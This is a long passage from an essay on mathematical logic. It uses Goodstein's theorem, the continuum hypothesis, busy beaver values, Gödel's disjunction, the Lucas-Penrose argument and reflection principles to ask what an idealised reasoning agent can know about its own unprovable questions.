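Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, is that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach 0. To build one, we write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next number. We then write that number in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. The numbers keep growing for so long that the count of steps before the sequence reaches 0 has more than 120 million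 digits.

His proof replaces the base at each stage with ω, the smallest infinite ordinal:

- 4 = 2² becomes ω^ω.
- 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 = 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1.

Raising the base makes the number larger but leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so the numbers must eventually reach 0.

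The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris with showing in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem. Peano arithmetic can prove the theorem for any particular starting number, because a finite calculation is enough. But it can't prove that every descending sequence of the ordinals in Goodstein's argument ends, which is the principle behind Gentzen's consistency proof.

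If we learn that Peano arithmetic can't settle whether E has a solution, we can conclude that it has none. We can't infer Goodstein's theorem in the same way. If some Goodstein sequence never reached 0, Peano arithmetic might be unable to prove that, since the proof would have to cover infinitely many steps. The theorem therefore belongs in categories 2 and 3 relative to Peano arithmetic. Someone has to supply the argument about ordinals, but most mathematicians find its principles evident once they see them.

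### The continuum hypothesis

Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC can't refute it, if ZFC is consistent. He described a restricted universe of sets, L, built in stages, where each stage contains only sets definable from the one before. All the axioms of ZFC hold in L, and so does the continuum hypothesis. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can't prove the hypothesis either, using forcing, a technique he invented for adding new sets to a model of set theory.

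These two proofs give no indication of whether the hypothesis is true, so it belongs in category 2. If category 4 is empty, the hypothesis must also be in either 3 or 5. Placing it in 3 would require finding an evident axiom that settles it, and placing it in 5 would require showing that nobody could ever find such an axiom. It is hard to imagine how anyone could show this.

Set theorists have candidate axioms that would settle the continuum hypothesis. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that David Asperó and Ralf Schindler had proved that one of two rival axioms implies the other. Both axioms imply that the hypothesis is false. Asperó and Schindler (2025), in *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem*, describe a revival of interest in the problem. The agreement between the two axioms is some evidence against the hypothesis, but it doesn't make either axiom evident.

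Gödel's attempts to settle the continuum hypothesis suggest that judgements about evidence can be unstable. In 1970 he wrote a paper arguing that the number of reals is ℵ₂, one size larger than the hypothesis implies, but Donald Martin found an error in it. Van Atten and Kennedy recount that Gödel then wrote a second manuscript, for himself, deriving the hypothesis from an axiom he called highly plausible. By 1975 he thought he had proved the hypothesis false. *Formalism 25* (2025) quotes the set theorist Joel David Hamkins, who rejects the search for a single answer. He argues that there are many universes of sets, and that we already know how the hypothesis behaves across them. Whether absolutely undecidable sentences exist is a wider question than this case.

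Van Atten and Kennedy explain that neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation allows ZFC to prove any new statement of arithmetic. The equation agent, whose goal concerns only whole-number equations, can therefore leave the hypothesis undecided forever without leaving any more equations unsettled.

### Busy beaver numbers

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules with one row for each of its states. When started on a blank tape, some machines eventually stop and others run forever. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and two symbols that stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The proof, which a computer program checked in full, determines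 whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops.

Anyone who knows BB(n) can run any n-state machine for that many steps to find out whether it ever halts. So no sound theory can prove the value of BB(n) for every n, because a program could then solve the halting problem by searching the theory's theorems for these values.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records the smallest number of states n for which ZFC is known to be unable to prove the value of BB(n). In May 2016 it was 7,910, and since 21 October 2026 it has been 215. The 215-state machine lists proofs from the axioms of set theory (omitting the axiom of choice, which makes no difference here) and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC proved that BB(215) is some number b, it could also prove that this machine is still running after b steps, so that the machine never stops and set theory is consistent. By the second incompleteness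 theorem, ZFC can't prove this if it is consistent.

The statement that the 215-state machine never stops is in category 1, like F. But the statement that gives the value of BB(215) is in category 2, because learning that ZFC can't prove it doesn't tell us what the value is.

The true threshold may be far below 215. Aaronson (2025), in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, suggested that ZFC may already fail at 7, 8 or 9 states. The threshold affects how often an agent would run into its limits. Van Atten and Kennedy suggest that ZFC may be "empirically complete" for arithmetic, meaning that it leaves open only arithmetical sentences that someone contrived to be undecidable. The 215-state machine fits this description, since its designers built it to search for a contradiction. If Aaronson is right, though, ZFC also leaves open the behaviour of some very short programs that nobody designed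 to be difficult.

It can be very hard to tell whether a question is undecidable or only difficult. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built a system that found exact rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines and proved them correct. Even with these rules, nobody knows whether the machines stop. The question may be undecidable in ZFC, or a proof may exist that nobody has found.

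### Proofs too long to write

Some sentences are provable in T only by proofs too long for any physical agent to write down. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "S has no proof in T with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had such a short proof, T would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that S is false, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, every proof of S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. T does prove S, because only finitely many strings have fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and T can prove of each one that it is not a proof of S.

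The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so an agent that searches for a proof of S in T will fail just as surely as one that searches for a proof of F. Yet S isn't undecidable in T, so none of the five categories applies to it. Adding Con(T) as an axiom gives S a proof of manageable length, which formalizes the previous paragraph's argument that S has no short proof. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger theory can have much shorter proofs of sentences a weaker theory already proves. A physical agent might therefore have reason to adopt a new axiom even if it cared only about sentences its old theory could prove.

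### Fitch's argument

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that if there is a truth an agent doesn't know, there is also a truth it can't know. Let p be a truth the agent doesn't know. Then "p is true and I do not know it" is true of the agent. If the agent knew this, it would know both halves. It would know p from the first half, but the second half would also have to be true, so it would not know p. This is a contradiction, so the agent can't know the sentence. The argument doesn't depend on arithmetic or axioms. It assumes only that knowing "A and B" involves knowing A and knowing B, and that whatever is known is true.

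For example, BB(215) is either even or odd, and no agent today knows which. So one of these sentences is true of the agent:

- BB(215) is even and I do not know that it is.
- BB(215) is odd and I do not know that it is.

The agent can know that one of them is true, but not which one. Another agent who learned that BB(215) is even could know that the first sentence is true of the agent who hasn't learned it. If that agent learned it too, the sentence would become false.

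The agent therefore can't come to know the true sentence by searching further. At most, it can learn whether BB(215) is even, which would make that sentence false. Wanting to know whether BB(215) is even is already a reason to search, and Fitch's argument doesn't add another.

### No consistent theory proves that a sentence is unprovable

An agent can know that it doesn't currently know p by checking its memory. Knowing that it will never prove p is much harder, because this is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs. If T is consistent, it can't prove of any sentence that the sentence is unprovable in T.

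The reason is that an inconsistent theory proves everything, so even one unprovable sentence guarantees consistency. T can follow this reasoning. Suppose T proves ¬□φ for some sentence φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. ⊥ → φ, because a falsehood implies everything.
2. □(⊥ → φ), from 1 by D1.
3. □⊥ → □φ, from 2 by D2.
4. ¬□φ → ¬□⊥, from 3.
5. ¬□⊥, from 4 and the assumption.

Line 5 is Con(T), so by the second incompleteness theorem T is inconsistent. The result covers even obvious falsehoods. A consistent agent that reasons from Peano arithmetic can refute 0 = 1, but it can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. It also can't prove that "E has no solution" is unprovable, though it is. If the agent accepts a limit only after proving that the limit exists, it can never accept one while reasoning from T alone.

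No program can list exactly the sentences that are undecidable in T, so the agent can't rely on getting such a list from elsewhere and looking up E before it starts to search. If a program could produce the list, we could run it alongside a program that lists the theorems of T. For any sentence φ, either φ would eventually appear on the list of undecidable sentences, or φ or its negation would appear among the theorems. We would then have a method for deciding whether T proves φ.

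If T is consistent, no program can correctly determine, for every sentence, whether T proves it. Suppose one could. T can prove the result of any finished run of a program, so there would be a formula B for which T proves B(φ) whenever T proves φ, and ¬B(φ) whenever it doesn't. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence D is provably equivalent in T to ¬B(D). If T proves D, it also proves B(D), and hence ¬D, so it is inconsistent. If T doesn't prove D, it proves ¬B(D), and hence D, a contradiction. A program can still list infinitely many undecidable sentences of T, but it will always miss some.

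### Accepting a limit on condition

T can often prove that, if T is consistent, a particular sentence is unprovable in T. For example, the proof of the second incompleteness theorem shows that T proves Con(T) → ¬□G, where G is the Gödel sentence, so the agent can prove "if I am consistent, I will never prove G". It can prove the same about any sentence it has refuted, and an agent that reasons from ZFC can prove it about the continuum hypothesis and its negation.

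Suppose T is Peano arithmetic and E is an equation whose solutions would code proofs of a contradiction in T. (According to BusyBeaverWiki, Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed such an equation for a version of set theory in 2012.) Then "E has no solution" amounts to Con(T), which T proves equivalent to G. So the agent can prove that, if it is consistent, it will never prove that E has no solution.

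This should be enough for the agent to stop looking for that proof, if it wants proofs only as a guide to the truth. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search will fail. If it is inconsistent, the search will eventually succeed, but the proof will be worthless because Peano arithmetic will also prove the opposite. Consistency matters more to the search for a solution to E, since a solution would reveal a contradiction. The more the agent doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the more reason it has to keep substituting numbers.

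An agent can't accept every limit conditionally. For example, T can't prove "if I am consistent, I shall never prove that I am inconsistent". T fails to prove its own inconsistency exactly when T plus the axiom Con(T) is consistent. So if T proved this conditional, the enlarged theory would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. The conditional is even false for some theories, such as Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. An agent can derive the conditional by also assuming that T proves no false claims that a number with some checkable property exists. But a program can list everything T proves under any fixed assumption, so if the assumption is true, the agent will still fail to identify some sentences as unprovable in T.

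### Moving to a stronger theory

One reply is that the agent needn't stay inside T. If it adopts Con(T) as an axiom, it can drop the condition that T is consistent and prove that T doesn't prove G. Gödel made a similar point in a lecture text from about 1931, which van Atten and Kennedy quote.

After adding the axiom, the agent reasons from the new theory, but it has proved only the limits of the old one, T. For the same reason as before, it can't prove outright that any particular sentence is unprovable in the new theory. Its conclusions about T are also only as reliable as the axiom it added. Whether accepting T already commits the agent to such an extension is a separate question.

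A poorly chosen axiom can also rule out better ones. The axiom that every set belongs to L, Gödel's restricted universe, settles many questions, including the continuum hypothesis, which it implies. But Dana Scott showed in 1961 that it is incompatible with measurable cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set. Axioms asserting that such sets exist settle further whole-number equations, so ruling them out would be a serious drawback for the equation agent.

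An agent can reduce the risk by testing an axiom's consequences. Martin first proved Borel determinacy, a theorem about infinite games, by assuming that a measurable cardinal exists, and in 1975 he proved it from ZFC alone. Confirmations like this are evidence that an axiom is safe, but they don't prove that it is.

Even with a true and well-chosen new axiom, the agent can't prove everything about the limits of its old theory, T. A program can list every sentence that the new theory proves to be undecidable in T, but no program can list all and only the sentences that are undecidable in T. So however strong the new theory is, some sentences will be undecidable in T without the agent being able to prove that they are.

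## Whether reason must be able to answer every question it asks

Gödel thought that a rational mind could answer every mathematical question it asked. If he was right, an agent that expects never to answer some of its mathematical questions is accepting a defect in its own reasoning. His argument has little force for most agents, and none for an agent that knows it is a program.

### Kant and Hilbert

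Immanuel Kant began the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) by saying that human reason is burdened by its own nature with questions it can neither dismiss nor answer. He meant metaphysical questions, such as whether the world had a beginning in time. Kant thought people would feel the pull of these questions even after they understood why they couldn't answer them, just as the moon looks larger near the horizon even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. The astronomer doesn't act on the illusion, and an agent could likewise feel the pull of an unanswerable question and still choose not to search any further.

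Kant didn't think mathematics contained such questions. Later in the *Critique* he wrote that in pure mathematics we can demand a definite answer to every question that arises within it. One of his examples was the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Johann Heinrich Lambert had proved that no fraction equals this ratio, and Kant accepted that proof as a definite answer.

Hilbert took a similar view in his address to the 1900 mathematical congress in Paris. According to PlanetMath's *from Hilbert’s tenth problem to Gödel’s trichotomy*, he presented a list of problems for the new century and reflected on the human faculty that makes mathematics possible. He held that mathematicians can settle every definite problem, either by solving it or by proving that it has no solution. He put this as "We must know. We will know" in a lecture at Königsberg in September 1930, the day after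 Gödel announced his first theorem in the same city.

The theorem doesn't refute what Hilbert said in 1900, because he counted a proof of impossibility as settling a problem. His tenth problem asked for a method for telling whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. Matiyasevich's work implies that no such method exists, so the problem is settled by Hilbert's standard.

But we can't end the inquiry into an equation like E by proving that the question is unanswerable. A proof that no reasoning could ever settle whether E has a solution would show that E has none, just as a proof that Peano arithmetic leaves E open would. It would therefore settle the question. There may be equations that no reasoning can settle, but nobody can prove that a particular equation is one of them.

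### Gödel's argument

A statement is *absolutely undecidable* if no axioms that reason could come to see as evident would settle it. According to *On the question of absolute undecidability* (2010), Gödel was quick to point out that his theorems, which concern one theory at a time, don't produce an example. Van Atten and Kennedy quote his remark that the conviction that yes-or-no problems are always decidable "remains untouched by these results". Gödel went further in a list of his beliefs from about 1960, which included the claim that there are systematic methods for solving all problems, even in art (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

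Hao Wang, a logician who recorded many conversations with Gödel, published an argument of his for this optimism in 1974. Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, quotes the main sentence. If some problems were absolutely undecidable, Gödel said, human reason would be "utterly irrational by asking questions it cannot answer" while insisting that only reason can answer them. The argument seems to be this:

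1. Human reason asks mathematical questions.
2. It holds that only reason can answer them.
3. If it asked such questions and couldn't answer them, it would be irrational.
4. Human reason is not irrational.
5. So human reason can answer every mathematical question it asks.

People, rather than reason itself, ask questions, and they have asked only finitely many. The language of arithmetic can express infinitely many, most of them too long for anyone to read. If the argument covers only the questions people ask, all the others could still be absolutely undecidable. If it covers every question the language can express, its first premise is false, because nobody has asked most of them or has any reason to. The equation agent does ask about every equation on its list, because its goal requires it to, but a rule for generating equations doesn't guarantee that the answers are provable.

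The claim that only reason can answer mathematical questions can be read in two ways. It may mean that if anything can answer them, reason can. This is plausible, since no experiment will show that an equation has no solution, but some of the questions may still be unanswerable. In the same sense, only a doctor could cure a certain patient, even if the disease turns out to be incurable. The claim may instead mean that reason can answer them and nothing else can. It would then be inconsistent to hold that some are unanswerable, but this second reading assumes what Gödel was trying to prove.

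The weakest premise is the third. A historian who asks what was in a lost letter isn't irrational, even if every copy burned centuries ago. It would be irrational to keep searching after learning that no copy survives, but asking the question was still reasonable. An agent also can't tell in general which questions it will be able to answer. It could ask only about addition, where Presburger's axioms settle every question, but it would then give up many questions about multiplication that it could have answered, and it is hard to see how that would make it more rational.

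According to Wang, Gödel also argued that human reason is in good order by pointing to the parts of mathematics that people have developed completely, such as the theory of Diophantine equations of degree two or less in two unknowns. Unexpected laws provide beautiful and practical solutions to every problem in that theory, and Gödel took this to justify optimism about the rest of mathematics. But the sample is biased, because mathematicians complete a theory only where the problems turn out to be tractable. Adding unknowns can convert any Diophantine equation into one of degree four or less, so Matiyasevich's result already rules out a general method for equations of degree four. Each of those equations might still have its own proof, but they show no sign of the perfection that impressed Gödel.

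### How far new axioms have borne him out

Optimism about mathematics looks more plausible when judged by the search for new axioms. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes the simplest kind of progress. Second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the pattern continues into set theory. Each theory settles a sentence that the previous one left open, but leaves a new one open.

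According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel proposed two tests for less obvious axioms. One is whether the axiom follows from a clear analysis of the concepts involved, such as the concept of a set. The other is whether the axiom is successful, which includes having plausible consequences.

The best case for Gödel is probably the theory of projective sets, which are sets of points built from simple sets by repeatedly taking shadows and complements. ZFC doesn't settle whether every projective set on a line has a well-defined length. In the 1980s Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin showed that sufficiently strong axioms about large infinite sets imply that they all do. The same axioms answer most of the other classical questions about projective sets, and set theorists who accept them point to how well the answers fit together. However, such axioms don't settle the continuum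 hypothesis, which Gödel had expected new axioms to decide.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom that every set belongs to L, Gödel's restricted universe, answers essentially all questions of set theory except those that arise from the incompleteness theorems. In 1938 Gödel wrote that this axiom seemed to complete set theory in a natural way. By 1947 he found it implausible, and he came to think that the universe of sets should be as large as possible. If reason required only that every question have an answer, he should have kept the axiom. He gave it up because he wanted the answers to be true, and an agent with the same aim must sometimes leave a question open even when an answer is available.

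People have answered many questions that once seemed hopeless. The record would be the same even if a few questions were absolutely undecidable, so it is a much better reason to keep looking for axioms than to accept Gödel's conclusion.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel was more careful in his 1951 Gibbs lecture. He claimed only that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are absolutely undecidable Diophantine problems. He called this a "mathematically established fact" and noted that both alternatives could be true.

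Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that an idealised human mind could prove with unlimited time and memory and no mistakes. Suppose the first alternative is false, so that some program F lists exactly K.

1. Everything in K is true, so everything F lists is true.
2. F is therefore consistent, and Con(F) is true.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, F doesn't list Con(F).
4. F doesn't list the negation of Con(F) either, because the negation is false.
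5. Since F lists exactly K, the mind can prove neither Con(F) nor its negation.

Con(F) is then absolutely undecidable. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain Diophantine equation has no solution, so it would look just like an entry on the equation agent's list.

Gödel thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it can't be just the working of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If there are absolutely undecidable problems, he argued, mathematics can't be our own creation, because a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what he creates. The second argument seems wrong, because a programmer who writes a twenty-line program may not know whether it halts.

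Gödel privately believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that nothing is absolutely undecidable. The disjunction connects these beliefs, because it implies that if reason can answer every arithmetical question, no program can list everything reason can prove. So his argument about irrationality, if it worked, would also show that the mind is not a machine.

### Lucas and Penrose

Lucas, in a 1961 paper, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in a 1989 book, argued for the first alternative. Lucas wrote, in a line that Barcsák quotes, "Thanks to Gödel's theorem, the mind always has the last word." If someone claims that a program F lists everything I can prove, the argument goes, I can construct F's Gödel sentence G, which F doesn't prove if F is consistent. But I can see that G is true, so I can prove something F can't, and F doesn't describe me correctly.

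The problem is the claim that I can see that G is true. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already objected that I can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, which F can also prove. To go beyond F, I would have to know that F is consistent. If F lists everything I can prove, that means knowing that my own mathematical reasoning is consistent.

We may well know that a familiar theory such as Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is probably why the argument seems convincing. But Lucas and Penrose need us to know this for whatever program someone proposes. Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis is an unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and it can be stated as a claim that no number has a certain checkable property. If it is false, Peano arithmetic can refute it by a calculation,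 so the enlarged theory is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true, so the theory is consistent. Anyone who could just see whether this theory is consistent could therefore see whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The same construction works for the button agent. Adding "P never halts" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent theory exactly when P never halts, so a mind that could always recognise consistency could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. As Koellner says, crediting the mind with this ability at the start assumes the conclusion.

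Lucas replied that the mind can use informal arguments for consistency that go beyond any formal system. Raatikainen answers, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, that if these arguments fall short of mathematical certainty, a machine could have equally good grounds for believing that it is consistent. If they do provide certainty, Lucas needs there to be mathematically certain proofs that nobody could formalise even in principle, and Gödel's theorems give no reason to think there are any. Raatikainen adds that our confidence in consistency varies by theory. It is very high for weak systems of arithmetic and lower for set theory, and we may have no idea whether an unfamiliar theory of great strength is consistent.

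According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Lucas conceded part of the case in 1968, agreeing with Benacerraf that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

### What can be proved about the disjunction

Koellner examines how much of this follows if one grants Lucas and Penrose a very powerful notion of what the mind can prove. He works in EAT, which adds Tarski's principles for truth to epistemic arithmetic, the system Alexander uses. EAT's truth predicate applies only to sentences that don't contain that predicate, so Tarski's theorem doesn't make the system inconsistent.

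| Claim | Does EAT prove it? |
|---|---|
| A program that lists only truths of arithmetic leaves some out. | Yes |
| If the mind can prove that a program lists only truths, it can prove something that program doesn't list. | Yes |
| Gödel's disjunction | Yes |
| There is no particular program that the mind knows to be its own. | Yes |
| The mind is not equivalent to any program. | No |
| The mind can't know that it is equivalent to some program. | No |

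The fourth claim is Reinhardt's theorem, and EAT can't prove the last two because Carlson's machine satisfies EAT's axioms. Koellner suggests that the difference between the fourth claim and the fifth may have misled Lucas and Penrose. Penrose's second argument, from 1994, requires a truth predicate that also applies to sentences about truth. EAT doesn't have one, so these results don't cover that argument.

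### Whether the disjunction means anything

Proving the disjunction in EAT assumes that there is such a thing as what the human mind can prove. Koellner grants this for the sake of argument but says he is sceptical of the terms of the debate. Avron (2020) collects similar doubts in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*. The logician Solomon Feferman observed that hardly any mathematician would regard "the human mind" as a mathematically clear concept. George Boolos found it far from obvious what it would mean for a mind to be a finite machine. The philosopher Timothy Williamson called Gödel's general talk of the human mind "dangerously misleading". Shapiro, another critic of the disjunction, has questioned whether there is any definite way to idealise from real mathematicians, who make mistakes and die, to one with no such limits.

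It is a theorem that any set of arithmetical sentences either differs from the set of arithmetical truths or cannot be listed by any program. Gödel's disjunction comes from applying this theorem to "everything humans can demonstrate." That requires the phrase to pick out a definite set, and Avron doubts that it does, because mathematicians disagree about which proofs are valid. For most of history, nearly all of them rejected proofs that treat an infinite collection as a completed whole, but most now accept such proofs. No theorem can settle whether human mathematics nevertheless has a definite extent, so Gödel was wrong to call the disjunction a mathematically established fact.

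These objections seem right about people, but they don't apply to programs. If an agent runs a fixed program without outside interference, the sentences it will ever prove form a definite set. Avron's theorem applies to this set without any assumption about minds, so if everything in the set is true, the set leaves out some truths.

### An agent that knows it is a program

Carlson showed that an agent can know that everything it proves is true and that it is some program, without knowing which one. Such an agent can also follow the proof of Gödel's disjunction, so it can prove that there is a Diophantine equation that has no solution but that it will never prove has none. It can't identify the equation, for the same reason that nobody can prove E absolutely undecidable. An agent that knows its exact program, like Alexander's machine, can write down such an equation, the one that expresses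 its own consistency, but it can accept this limit only on the assumption that it is consistent.

New axioms don't remove the limit. If the agent finds them by following its program, everything it proves from them is part of that program's output. The same holds if it rewrites itself, because one program can run the original agent and then whatever the agent turns itself into. Someone outside could supply a true axiom the agent would never have found alone, and the agent could then settle some equations it would otherwise have left open. But if it then runs without further help, it is again a program with its own limit.

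This agent would be irrational by Gödel's standard, because it asks questions that it thinks only reasoning can answer and knows that it can't answer all of them. But it would fail the standard however well it reasoned, and so would any successor it could build that asked about the same equations and proved only truths. Gödel might have accepted this, since he didn't think that a rational mind could be a machine. Even so, the agent would have no reason to search harder or rebuild itself to meet the standard, because it knows that neither would work.

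The agent may still have good reason to work on any particular equation. The proof that some equations will remain unanswered doesn't identify which ones, so a given equation might be settled by another hour of searching or by an axiom the agent hasn't considered. Whether another hour is worthwhile depends on how much an answer would serve the agent's goal and how likely the agent is to find one.

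## Whether accepting a theory commits an agent to more than it proves

An agent that doesn't mind leaving questions open might still have to keep extending its axioms, just because it accepts the ones it has. Someone who reasons from Peano arithmetic presumably believes that all its theorems are true, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this. The philosopher Walter Dean named the *implicit commitment thesis*, the view that accepting a theory's axioms commits a person to further statements, in the same language, that the axioms don't settle. Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, trace the idea to logicians of the 1950s and 1960s. They quote Feferman's later remark that Gödel's theorems point to ever larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

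If accepting a theory commits an agent to more than the theory proves, then every theory the agent accepts gives it grounds for accepting a stronger one. But an agent may not want to extend its theory, and the best arguments for this view show only that it has grounds to do so.

### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

By Tarski's theorem, no single sentence in the language of T means "everything T proves is true". Logicians use these substitutes:

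- *The consistency statement*, Con(T): T doesn't prove 0 = 1.
- *Local reflection*: □φ → φ, with one axiom for each sentence φ.
- *Uniform reflection*: "for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)", with one axiom for each formula φ(x) that has a blank for a number.

Adding Con(PA) to Peano arithmetic (PA) gives a theory that proves PA consistent. A program can still list the axioms, so by the second incompleteness theorem the new theory doesn't prove its own consistency. PA with local reflection, which says for each sentence φ that if PA proves φ then φ is true, does prove the new theory consistent. If PA + Con(PA) were inconsistent, PA would prove that Con(PA) is false, and by local reflection Con(PA) would be false. But local reflection also implies Con(PA), which is the instance where φ is 0 = 1. So local reflection is stronger than the consistency statement, although PA with local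 reflection can't prove its own consistency either.

Uniform reflection is stronger still, as Goodstein's theorem shows. For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA also proves the general statement that it has such a proof for every starting number, by formalising an argument of Gentzen's. Adding uniform reflection lets us infer Goodstein's theorem, which says that the sequence reaches 0 for every starting number.

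Adding local reflection to PA isn't enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. If PA proves φ, the axiom □φ → φ adds nothing new. If PA doesn't prove φ, the axiom follows from the true sentence "no number codes a proof of φ". This is a *universal sentence*, one stating that every number has some property a program can check. "E has no solution" is another. So anything the agent can prove with local reflection also follows from PA and the true universal sentences, and Goodstein's theorem doesn't follow from these.

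Nicolai and Piazza report a result that Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy published in 1968. Adding uniform reflection to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀, the limit of the ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gentzen used this form of induction to prove PA consistent. The resulting theory can't prove its own consistency.

### Continuing past every finite stage

Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ together with reflection for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ together with reflection for T₁, and so on. An agent that accepts all of these theories can combine them into one theory, T_ω, whose axioms a program can list. T_ω doesn't prove its own consistency, so the agent can add reflection for it and get T_(ω+1). Ordinals label the later stages, through ω·2, ω², ω^ω and beyond. At a stage like ω, which has no stage immediately before it, the agent combines all the earlier theories.

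To write down reflection for T_ω, the agent needs a program that lists the axioms of T_ω, so it needs a program that presents the ordinal ω. A program can present an ordinal by ordering the natural numbers. For example, putting all the even numbers before all the odd numbers gives ω·2. Many programs present the same ordinal, and the resulting theories can prove different things.

Turing noticed how much depends on this choice. In 1939 he proved that, for any true universal sentence, iterating local reflection along some presentation of ω + 1 gives a theory that proves it (recounted in Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*). So if an equation has no solution, the equation agent could find a proof of this just past the first infinite stage.

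A simpler version of Turing's trick shows what is wrong with this plan. Suppose a program lists the axioms of PA, but before printing each one it checks whether some more numbers solve equation E. If it finds a solution, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. Since E has no solution, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. Call the theory, as described by this program, PA*. PA proves that if E has a solution, PA* is inconsistent. So an agent that adds the axiom Con(PA*) can immediately prove that E has no solution. But it has good reason to accept Con(PA*) only if it knows that the program never adds 0 = 1, which means knowing that E has no solution. Turing put a check like this in the program that presents the ordinal.

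Turing also conjectured that iterated local reflection could reach every truth of arithmetic. Feferman refuted this. The argument about universal sentences applies at every stage, so Goodstein's theorem, for one, stays out of reach. But in 1962 Feferman proved that the conjecture does hold for uniform reflection. Pakhomov and colleagues give a short proof of this completeness theorem. For a sentence φ, it goes as follows:

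1. Write a program that puts numbers in an order which contains an infinite descent exactly when φ is false. The descent would encode a systematic set of counterexamples to φ.
2. Show that induction along this order implies φ.
3. Show, using Löb's theorem, that iterating uniform reflection along the order, and then once more, proves induction along it.

Feferman's construction needed ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues show that much shorter orders are enough. The length required depends on how often the sentence φ alternates between "for every number" and "there is a number". If φ is true, starts with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks, an order of length ω^n + 1 is enough. They prove that some true sentences with 2n blocks require more than ω^n. With the ordinal notations Feferman used, all the lengths needed are below ω^ω.

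These proofs give the agent no method for finding truths. The order in step 1 is safe to follow only if it has no infinite descent, which is the case exactly when φ is true. The construction also works for a false φ, and the agent would then prove something false. The agent also cannot choose one program in advance and use it for every question, because a program could list the resulting theory, which would therefore be incomplete. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) mentions that Feferman found infinitely long paths through the ordinal notations along which uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. But nobody can define such a path, even with a formula that starts by asserting that some set of numbers exists. Feferman emphasised how little these theorems help anyone gain knowledge.

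### Allowing only justified steps

Kreisel proposed a stricter procedure. According to *Poincaré-Weyl's predicativity*, an order becomes available only after it has been defined and recognised as a *well-order*, meaning an order with no infinite descending sequence, at an earlier stage. Logicians call a sequence of theories that follows this rule an *autonomous progression*. The rule excludes Turing's trick because the agent must prove that an order is a well-order before using it.

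Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently worked out how far such a progression goes for a *predicativist*, someone who accepts the natural numbers but accepts a set of numbers only if its definition doesn't refer to a collection that includes the set. On their analysis, a predicativist can justify every ordinal below one called Γ₀ at some stage, but can't justify Γ₀ itself. The ordinal ε₀ is the first α for which ω^α = α, and infinitely many others satisfy the same equation. One can list these ordinals in order, then list the ordinals that equal their own position in that list, and so on. Roughly, Γ₀ is the first ordinal that can't be reached from below by repeating this, even through infinitely many levels.

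In *Predicativity beyond Γ0*, Weaver (2005) argues that this analysis is mistaken and that predicativists can reach much larger ordinals. He objects to how it treats the step from proving that an order is a well-order to using that order in further reasoning. On the standard analysis, the predicativist can take this step in each case but doesn't accept the general statement that it is always valid. Accepting that statement would take the predicativist past Γ₀. In the mailing list discussion *"Refutation" of the Feferman-Schutte analysis of predicativism*, Weaver replied to critics that he found it hard to imagine how anyone could justify every instance without also justifying the general statement.

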